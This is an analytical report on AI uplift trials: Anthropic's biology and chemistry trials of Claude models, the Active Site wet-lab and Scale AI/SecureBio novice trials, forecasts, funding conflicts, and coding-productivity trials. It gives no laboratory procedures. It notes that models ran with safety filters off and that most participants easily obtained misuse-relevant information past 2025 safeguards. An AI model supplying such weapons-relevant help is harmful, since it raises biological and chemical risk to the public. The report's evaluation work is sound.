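Anthropic later gave trained biologists a more specific task, writing a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, ten biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as eleven with only the internet.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no experience with weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours to work. Six used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards off. The graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 checks for critical failures, any one of which would have made the whole procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet-only group.

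The trial had 28 human participants. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times on its own, and the total of 33 participants in some summaries includes those runs.

Mythos Preview's advantage over the control group was 1.73 times, lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although Anthropic judged the newer model far more capable. The ratios cannot be used to track improvement between models because each trial had its own control group and different conditions. Participants could spread their 16 hours over four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and over three in the Mythos Preview trial.

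A control group of six also limits the precision of the result. With six people in one group and twelve in the other, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the controls. The direction of that finding is believable because it agrees with the earlier trials, but the true effect may well be smaller than reported.

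| Model | Task | People with Claude | People with internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2024 version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | 8 in both groups together | | No sign of uplift |
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapon acquisition plan | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 63% against 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virus protocol | 10 | 11 | 1.97 times the control score |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virus protocol | 12 | 6 | 0.64 against 0.37 |
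| Claude Mythos 5 | Chemical agent plan | 7 | 3 | Moderate uplift, no scores published |

*Selected trials by Anthropic that had an internet-only control group.*

For the virus protocol, Anthropic decided in advance to look at errors as well as relative gains, and to treat a result as notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. They averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. The failure count is more informative than a ratio, because doubling a low score can still leave a plan that fails. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used it, which suggests that the biologists were adding little.

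Anthropic did not relax its safeguards because of this result. By then it had replaced its old levels with two thresholds, one for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons and one for helping expert teams create new ones. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the first threshold, but it applied strong filters anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would treat its next model, Claude Mythos 5, as having crossed the first threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. A small trial with an ambiguous result could no longer change the decision about known weapons, and attention moved to the second threshold.

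### Trials with few controls or none

Novel weapons are harder to test because there is no published procedure to grade against. Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a scenario involving a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic called this an uplift trial but described no group that worked without the model. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and thought the results were consistent with those of earlier models. Without a control group, a trial like this can show how good the plans were, but the graders have to judge how much the model contributed.

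For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan proved to have critical gaps. A chemistry trial did have a control arm, with seven PhD chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the three but published no scores, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" meant statistically significant or just large.

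Anthropic's strongest evidence about the second threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Every pair had Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. Outside graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

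This evidence is suggestive but weak. If the six pairs had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result is surprising mainly because specialists should have had an advantage, but the exercise included no specialists or generalists working without Mythos 5 to show how large that advantage normally is. Experts estimated the 40 to 95 days, which were not measured in a control group.

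Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. Because of this uncertainty, it again restricted what most customers could do. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology, and offered the unrestricted biological abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic kept a similar division for its latest models in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

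The human results published for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 included no group working without the model. Anthropic explained that it may skip demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It repeated the crop exercise with five pairs. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but RAND's study had already shown that such opinions are weak evidence.

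Much of the rest depended on expert ratings, on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With three raters, one person's opinion can change the overall assessment of a model's abilities in chemistry.

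### Outside reviews of the Mythos 5.1 findings

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 that September agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. They objected that the conclusion depended heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also thought that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, might understate the model's abilities. People had two to three hours for the test, while the model had a computing allowance that the reviewers valued at far less than the cost of the human work.

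The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version to examine other risks, such as the model acting on its own, so it could apparently have done the same for biology. Because the reviewers worked only from what the company had published, their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from the reported evidence, but it cannot show that the evidence was complete or that the experts' ratings were sound.

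The reviewers proposed that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should see all the non-public data behind the company's judgment, ask its staff follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. This would not require repeating any trial. As a precedent, they cited SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. SecureBio has the expertise for such a review, and its recent pre-release assessments include one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it designed or helped to design all three of the automated tests that Anthropic uses for known biological weapons, so it would be reviewing its own work on those tests. It could judge the human trials more independently.

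## The Active Site laboratory trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio trial

In February 2026, two groups outside the main AI developers published trials of whether AI helps untrained people with potentially dangerous biology. Both used models from mid-2025, but their main results differed. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, tested novices in a laboratory and found no significant difference between those who had AI and those who did not. Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio to test novices on written biology problems, and they reported that AI made the novices more than four times as accurate.

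### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier public laboratory trials, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants or fewer. Active Site recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so they were new to laboratory work but often not to biology. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

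Five tasks represented the steps of reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette. The next three were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble two rings of DNA called plasmids, and use cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The last was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues treated the three middle tasks as the core of the workflow. Each task used unrelated, low-risk materials, so someone who finished all five would not have built anything dangerous.

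Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. They had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The control arm of 76 people used the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their safety filters. Participants in the second arm could switch between models and received new ones as the companies released them, including GPT-5 with about two weeks left in the trial.

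All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before randomisation. Firewalls then blocked AI tools in the control arm, including the AI answers in search engines. Four control participants admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

### Randomisation, blinding and the analysis plan

Because space was limited, participants attended either a morning or an afternoon session, and Active Site randomised separately within each. An independent statistician made the assignments using public random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Active Site had registered in advance the exact times at which it would take the numbers, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result, and outsiders can check the procedure.

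The participants knew which arm they were in, but the investigators, the analysts and nearly all the staff did not. Two coordinators with no role in the design, assessment or analysis collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two arms together before anyone assessed them. Instruments took the key measurements, such as the share of living cells in a sample, so the results depended less on personal judgment than grading a written plan does.

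A separate three-person committee, also blinded, decided which participants had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis of those who followed the protocol. It judged attendance, not success at the tasks. One member, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, also co-authored the paper on the Scale AI trial.

Active Site registered the trial before participants started work. It registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun but before unblinding, when the investigators learned who had been in which arm. The delay allowed Active Site to replace its original z-test, an approximation that becomes unreliable when very few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test, which does not have this problem. Since the analysts could not yet compare the arms, they could not have picked the test that gave a preferred answer. Active Site has also published the analysis plan and its analysis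 and randomisation code, so outsiders can check far more than they can in Anthropic's trials.

### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the one-sided p-value was 0.759.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
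| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

*Success rates in the Active Site trial, from Hong and colleagues and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?**

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the simplest version of the z-test that Active Site first registered would have given about 0.04. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). This last result deserves less weight because it excludes people after randomisation and Active Site did not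 correct for testing several tasks.

Differences between individuals mattered a great deal. If success at each of the three core tasks had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1% of people would have completed all three at the control arm's success rates, or fewer than one person out of 76. Five people did, so the same capable people were probably succeeding at multiple tasks. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture, while access to AI multiplied those odds by about 1.8.

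Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too little statistical power. They had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting that gap. At the observed success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need roughly 250 people per arm. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI arm would have had the higher completion rate.

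After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that the effect of AI on one task gives some information about its effect on the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

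For the core sequence, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the ratio in the raw data was 0.79. The model attributes the small shortfall in finishers with AI mostly to chance, because people with AI did better on most of the separate tasks. This is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one help predict results on another, and Hong and colleagues built the model only after the planned analysis proved uninformative.

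The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps in a task are sequential, so an early lead will usually show up again at later steps even if AI gave no further help.

### The changed thresholds

Active Site changed some of its standards during the trial. So few people passed the pipetting task at first that it added an easier standard for moving on on the second day. It also let people who still fell short after ten days proceed. Before anyone had submitted a cloning sample, it reduced the amount of DNA required because the laboratory kit could not reliably yield more.

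The most important change came after the trial ended, when Active Site cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level. It explained that it had given participants too little plasmid to reach the original target, and it based the new target on what its own staff could achieve. Virus production is one of the three core tasks, so the change affected the main outcome.

The investigators lowered the threshold before unblinding, so they could not have chosen it to help one arm. The change could not reduce the number of finishers, and any increase would give the trial more power. Still, a better pilot would have revealed the problem in advance, and readers have to trust that the blinding held.

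### What forecasters expected

Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off with 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups is uncertain.

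The trial clearly contradicted the forecast of a 27% success rate in the AI arm, because the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 13%. It also makes a gain of 15 percentage points implausible, since the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But the median forecast also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is inside the trial's interval. It is therefore much less certain that the forecasters were wrong about the relative effect of AI than about how often novices would succeed.

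Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. It asked again about the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore treated the trial as relevant but not decisive, since a fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimate. For an actual repeat in 2026, they expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed, rising to 11% by 2030.

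### Who paid, who advised and who could stop publication

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the Active Site trial. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Forum, and this trial fits that description. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who works at METR, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing models. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model costs little once a team has recruited participants.

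According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how Active Site carried it out. That assurance does not cover publication, which a ten-person advisory board authorised after weighing the ethical risks. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. Two seats out of ten would not normally be enough to block a paper, but Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board made decisions or whether Active Site could have published without its approval. Even if some safety review is reasonable, it would be cleaner if no reviewer came from a body that AI developers fund.

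AI companies also helped design and run the study. Hong and colleagues thank named employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for this help. Three of those companies made the models in the trial, and they almost certainly made it possible to run the models without the filters. SecureBio and RAND staff helped too, and Scale AI contributed to operations.

The authors declared no competing interests, which may be accurate because such declarations usually concern the authors' own interests. The paper discloses the companies' help elsewhere, but someone who read only the declaration would not learn that an industry body paid for part of the trial.

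The result suited the Forum's members, but several features of the design made uplift easier to find. The models had no filters, the participants had been trained to use them, and Active Site tested only for a benefit and aimed for high statistical power. The result was uninformative on the main outcome largely because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The industry could have arranged that only by foreseeing a difficulty that virologists and biosecurity experts did not.

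### Novices and written problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices from two very different groups on problems from eight benchmarks. All the work took place on a computer ("in silico").

Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, worked through 206 questions over two months, alternating between answering with and without AI. Comparing people with themselves removes the risk that one group is more able than the other, but Zhang and colleagues alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

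Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is large, but the ten people who alternated between conditions answered most of the questions, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

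The controls also scored very low on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work. They got 5.1%, while people with AI got 27.7%. Participants had to mark every correct statement in a list of four to ten, so a random guess would be completely right about 6% of the time on a list of four and far less often on longer lists. Someone with only a search engine and an hour and a half could do little better than guess on the shorter lists.

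Novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But Zhang and colleagues gave the experts 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the corresponding tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that novices with AI can match experts under equal conditions.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, which they suggest left less room for uplift because no one had to search for it. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

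The Scale AI and SecureBio trial used less blinding than the Active Site trial. The researchers who collected the answers could not see the solutions, apart from those already public, and learned the results only after data collection. Most questions had fixed answers, so graders' opinions mattered little. Zhang and colleagues could not hide the arms from participants and could not rule out that some used AI on other devices, although participants were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat. They report no preregistration. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online, including Humanity's Last Exam. People with AI outscored the best model working alone most clearly on that test, and leaked questions may explain part of their lead.

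Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues used models with their ordinary safeguards. They report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. They based this figure on whether participants' written comments showed signs of trouble, so it includes anyone who never mentioned the safeguards. Many of the questions came from academic tests and may not have triggered refusals. The finding is a reason for concern about the safeguards of 2025, but a direct test of them would be stronger evidence.

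### What Scale AI and SecureBio had at stake

Scale AI earns money from the companies whose products it studies, and its customers have included OpenAI, Google and Meta. In June 2025, around the time of the trial, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The main models in the trial came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Meta. There is no sign that Meta influenced the study, but it could gain from a finding that its rivals' safeguards were weak.

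Scale AI also sells testing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results highlight the need for "sustained, interactive uplift evaluations", which would mean more work for organisations like theirs. The acknowledgements name no funder, so readers cannot tell whether Scale AI and SecureBio paid for the study themselves.

Alarming results support SecureBio's case for stronger safeguards. Scale AI and SecureBio staff also helped write several of the benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam, so they had some interest in showing that the tests matter.

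### Why the two headlines differ

Sponsorship does not clearly explain the gap between the results. An industry body helped to pay for the reassuring trial, and organisations that work on testing and biosecurity ran the alarming one. But Scale AI also depends on the industry, and SecureBio staff and Scale AI both helped with the Active Site trial. The difference in safeguards should have made the Active Site trial the more alarming one, because only its participants had models without the filters.

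The outcome measure explains much more. The models could answer many of the written questions by themselves, often better than the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. A novice could therefore improve a great deal by passing on the model's answer, and about 80% of participants asked for direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants who had a correct answer still had to carry out the procedure by hand, notice when it had gone wrong and keep going for weeks. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

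*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, likewise argues that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or the robots of a commercial "cloud laboratory" carry it out. The physical barriers that held back Active Site's participants would then matter much less.

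Participants lacked manual skill, but incorrect advice from the models was also an obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the Active Site participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. The cloning results fit this explanation well. Cloning was the only task on which the AI arm did worse, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials.

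Models that do very well on biology tests can still give novices bad advice, perhaps partly because experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in precise terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to realise what matters, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped a model to diagnose the problem. However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful in cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

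The choice of statistic also exaggerates the contrast between the two trials. Scale AI and SecureBio's headline result is an odds ratio of 4.16, while Active Site's pooled estimate is a ratio of success rates of 1.42. In percentage points, the gains were similar in the written trial (about 12, from 5%) and Active Site's cell culture task (13.6, from 55%). These different starting rates partly explain why the headline figures look so far apart. The contrast remains for the harder laboratory tasks, where the gain was only 6 points in virus production and there was none in cloning.

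SecureBio has taken a side in the debate about what the laboratory result means. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this view. More than half of the control arm learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, although many had thought that the task depended on tacit knowledge. But success fell quickly after that step, and fewer than one in five people completed either of the other core tasks.

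### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the Active Site trial object that it tested novices rather than trained biologists. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so they will benefit from a more capable model before novices do. If developers wait for clear uplift among novices before they tighten safeguards, skilled people may already have had dangerous help for years. Past attacks have also involved trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, employed science graduates in its weapons programme, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence scientist.

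A reasonable reply is that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would contain 0.2 on average. A model that made even a small share of novices competent could therefore add more danger than one that made experts somewhat faster. This argument assumes that murderous intent is equally common in both groups and leaves out how much further a novice has to go. Even so, it shows that expert trials would need to supplement novice trials, not replace them.

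Existing evidence about skilled people comes mostly from planning trials, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic ran with trained biologists. None of those biologists had to make a protocol work in a laboratory, the step at which Active Site's novices failed. A person with a biology degree and good bench skills who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain far more from AI than a beginner or a leading virologist.

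METR's Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, though he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established protocol. Experts also differ widely in experience, so chance could easily put the stronger ones in one arm. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and serves as their own control. This design needs two tasks of similar difficulty, and what people learn from the first could affect their performance on the second.

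Active Site has said it will repeat its trial as models improve and has suggested extending the method to PhD students. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year to keep up with AI companies' releases. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models or a laboratory uplift trial with experts.

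## Productivity trials run by AI developers

AI developers also run uplift trials of their coding assistants, and they have an interest in finding large gains. Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and Google all ran such trials between 2022 and 2024. The assistants mostly completed code as people typed, and AI agents that carry out whole programming tasks have since overtaken them, so the results are out of date. The trials still show how much a headline percentage depends on who took part and what the researchers measured.

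### GitHub's trial of Copilot

GitHub tested its coding assistant Copilot in May and June 2022, just before general release. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The task was complete when the server passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

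Thirty-five people in each arm finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so the true saving could be modest or very large.

The comparison of times leaves out the 25 people who did not finish, which partly undoes the randomisation. Fifteen of them were in the control arm, and if they were the weaker programmers there, the true gain could be larger than 55.8%. Other features of the trial may have inflated the estimate. The clock ran from when participants opened the task until their code first passed the tests, so it included any breaks, and participants had no financial reason to hurry after 150 minutes.

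Peng worked at Microsoft, two of his co-authors at GitHub and the fourth at MIT. They acknowledged that they had not examined code quality, and that a standard task differs from collaboration on a large project. No colleague had to review or maintain the code. They nevertheless discussed what a 55.8% gain would mean for US computing occupations, whose workers earn about $465 billion a year. Most of their participants lived in India or Pakistan, and the median income was between $10,000 and $19,000.

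### Google's test of its own tools

Google's researchers wanted a task closer to professional work. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 full-time Google engineers to work with or without three AI features in the company's own code editor (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to add a message-logging service to an existing set of ten files. As in GitHub's trial, the task was complete when the tests passed.

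Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and engineers without it 114. Paradis and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the time, which limits the influence of a few very slow people, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). But by chance, 44% of engineers in the AI arm spent at least five hours a day coding, compared with 28% of the control arm, and these heavy coders were faster with or without AI. After adjusting for this and other differences between engineers, they estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase (p = 0.086). In the abstract they call the saving significant but give the 21% estimate, which was not statistically significant.

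All the authors worked for Google, and they acknowledged that they could not fully remove the risk of bias in "evaluating our own team's developer tools". The tools were not available outside the company, and the authors said that Google's intellectual property made it difficult to have a contractor run the trial. That explanation is fair, but the restrictions also prevent outsiders from repeating the experiment. Google engineers already had general access to the AI features, so some in the control group had to switch off tools they were used to, which may have slowed them down. The trial did not cover code review or any aspect of quality that the tests missed.

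### Three companies and 26% more pull requests

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied software developers in their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a random selection of developers access to Copilot before the rest. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and add to the shared project.

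| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Pooled | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

*Estimated effect of using Copilot, from Cui and colleagues. The company samples add up to 5,120, slightly more than the pooled total they report.*

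Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who took up the tool because of the offer. If half of the developers with access use Copilot, and average output across everyone with access rises by 5%, the method assumes that non-users gained nothing and that users' output rose by 10%. This works if the offer affects output only through the tool. At Accenture, the offer came with training and encouragement from managers, which could also have affected output.

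The pooled estimate has a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. It gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft, which sells Copilot, accounts for about 64% of it. The other two companies together would give a gain of about 24%, close to Microsoft's figure, but with an interval from a 10% loss to a 57% gain. Their results therefore agree with the pooled estimate but could not establish a gain by themselves.

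Cui and colleagues disclosed several facts that weaken their headline result. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%. A comparison based on who had adopted Copilot, rather than on random assignment, gave a gain of only 6%. The randomised estimate is more credible in principle, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the method.

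*The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024) had six authors. Four were academics at MIT, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, and two worked at Microsoft, including Peng from the GitHub trial. Demirer stressed to MIT Sloan, his business school, that the companies had designed and run the experiments and that he and his colleagues analysed the data. Academic involvement could therefore improve the analysis but not the design. The study was registered only after the experiments had ended, so it lacks the protection of preregistration.

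Cui and colleagues examined code quality mainly at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. The time from submission to completion there showed no clear change. At Accenture, the share of successful builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) fell by 17%. The researchers did not measure how much effort reviewers spent on the additional code.

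A smaller trial, *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), gave no headline figure for output. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, randomly gave engineers at a large software company access to Copilot for three weeks. The final analysis included only 106 of the 228 eligible engineers, 64 of them in the two randomised groups. Participants came to see AI tools as more useful but no more trustworthy. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists the trial and a 2024 paper by Cui's team among field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests (those accepted into the shared code). Microsoft employees have therefore published disappointing results, although the *Dear Diary* abstract does not mention output.

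### Anthropic's trial of learning to code

In January 2026 Anthropic published a result more clearly unwelcome to a seller of coding tools. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant, and all could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Tamkin worked at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme.

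The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67% (p = 0.01). Anthropic described this as scoring "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. The paper's average difference of 4.15 marks out of 27 is slightly smaller, at about 15 points. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the loss could be small or very large.

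People with AI finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about three minutes slower to seven minutes faster. That range includes a saving of 21%, as in Google's trial, which would be about five minutes. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four control participants reached the 35-minute limit first, so it is unknown how much longer they would have needed.

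The speed result also depended on the design of the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because control participants struggled with Python details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details before the main trial, and the clear speed advantage disappeared. The hints suited a study of learning but made the trial a poor test of whether AI saves time. In earlier pilots, 25% to 35% of the control participants had used AI despite the rules, so Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and recorded people's screens.

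Commercial bias is an unlikely explanation for the quiz finding, because Anthropic sells an AI coding tool and the finding gives employers a reason to limit how junior staff use AI. Shen and Tamkin also preregistered the study and published notes on the screen recordings, so outsiders don't have to rely only on trust in the company.

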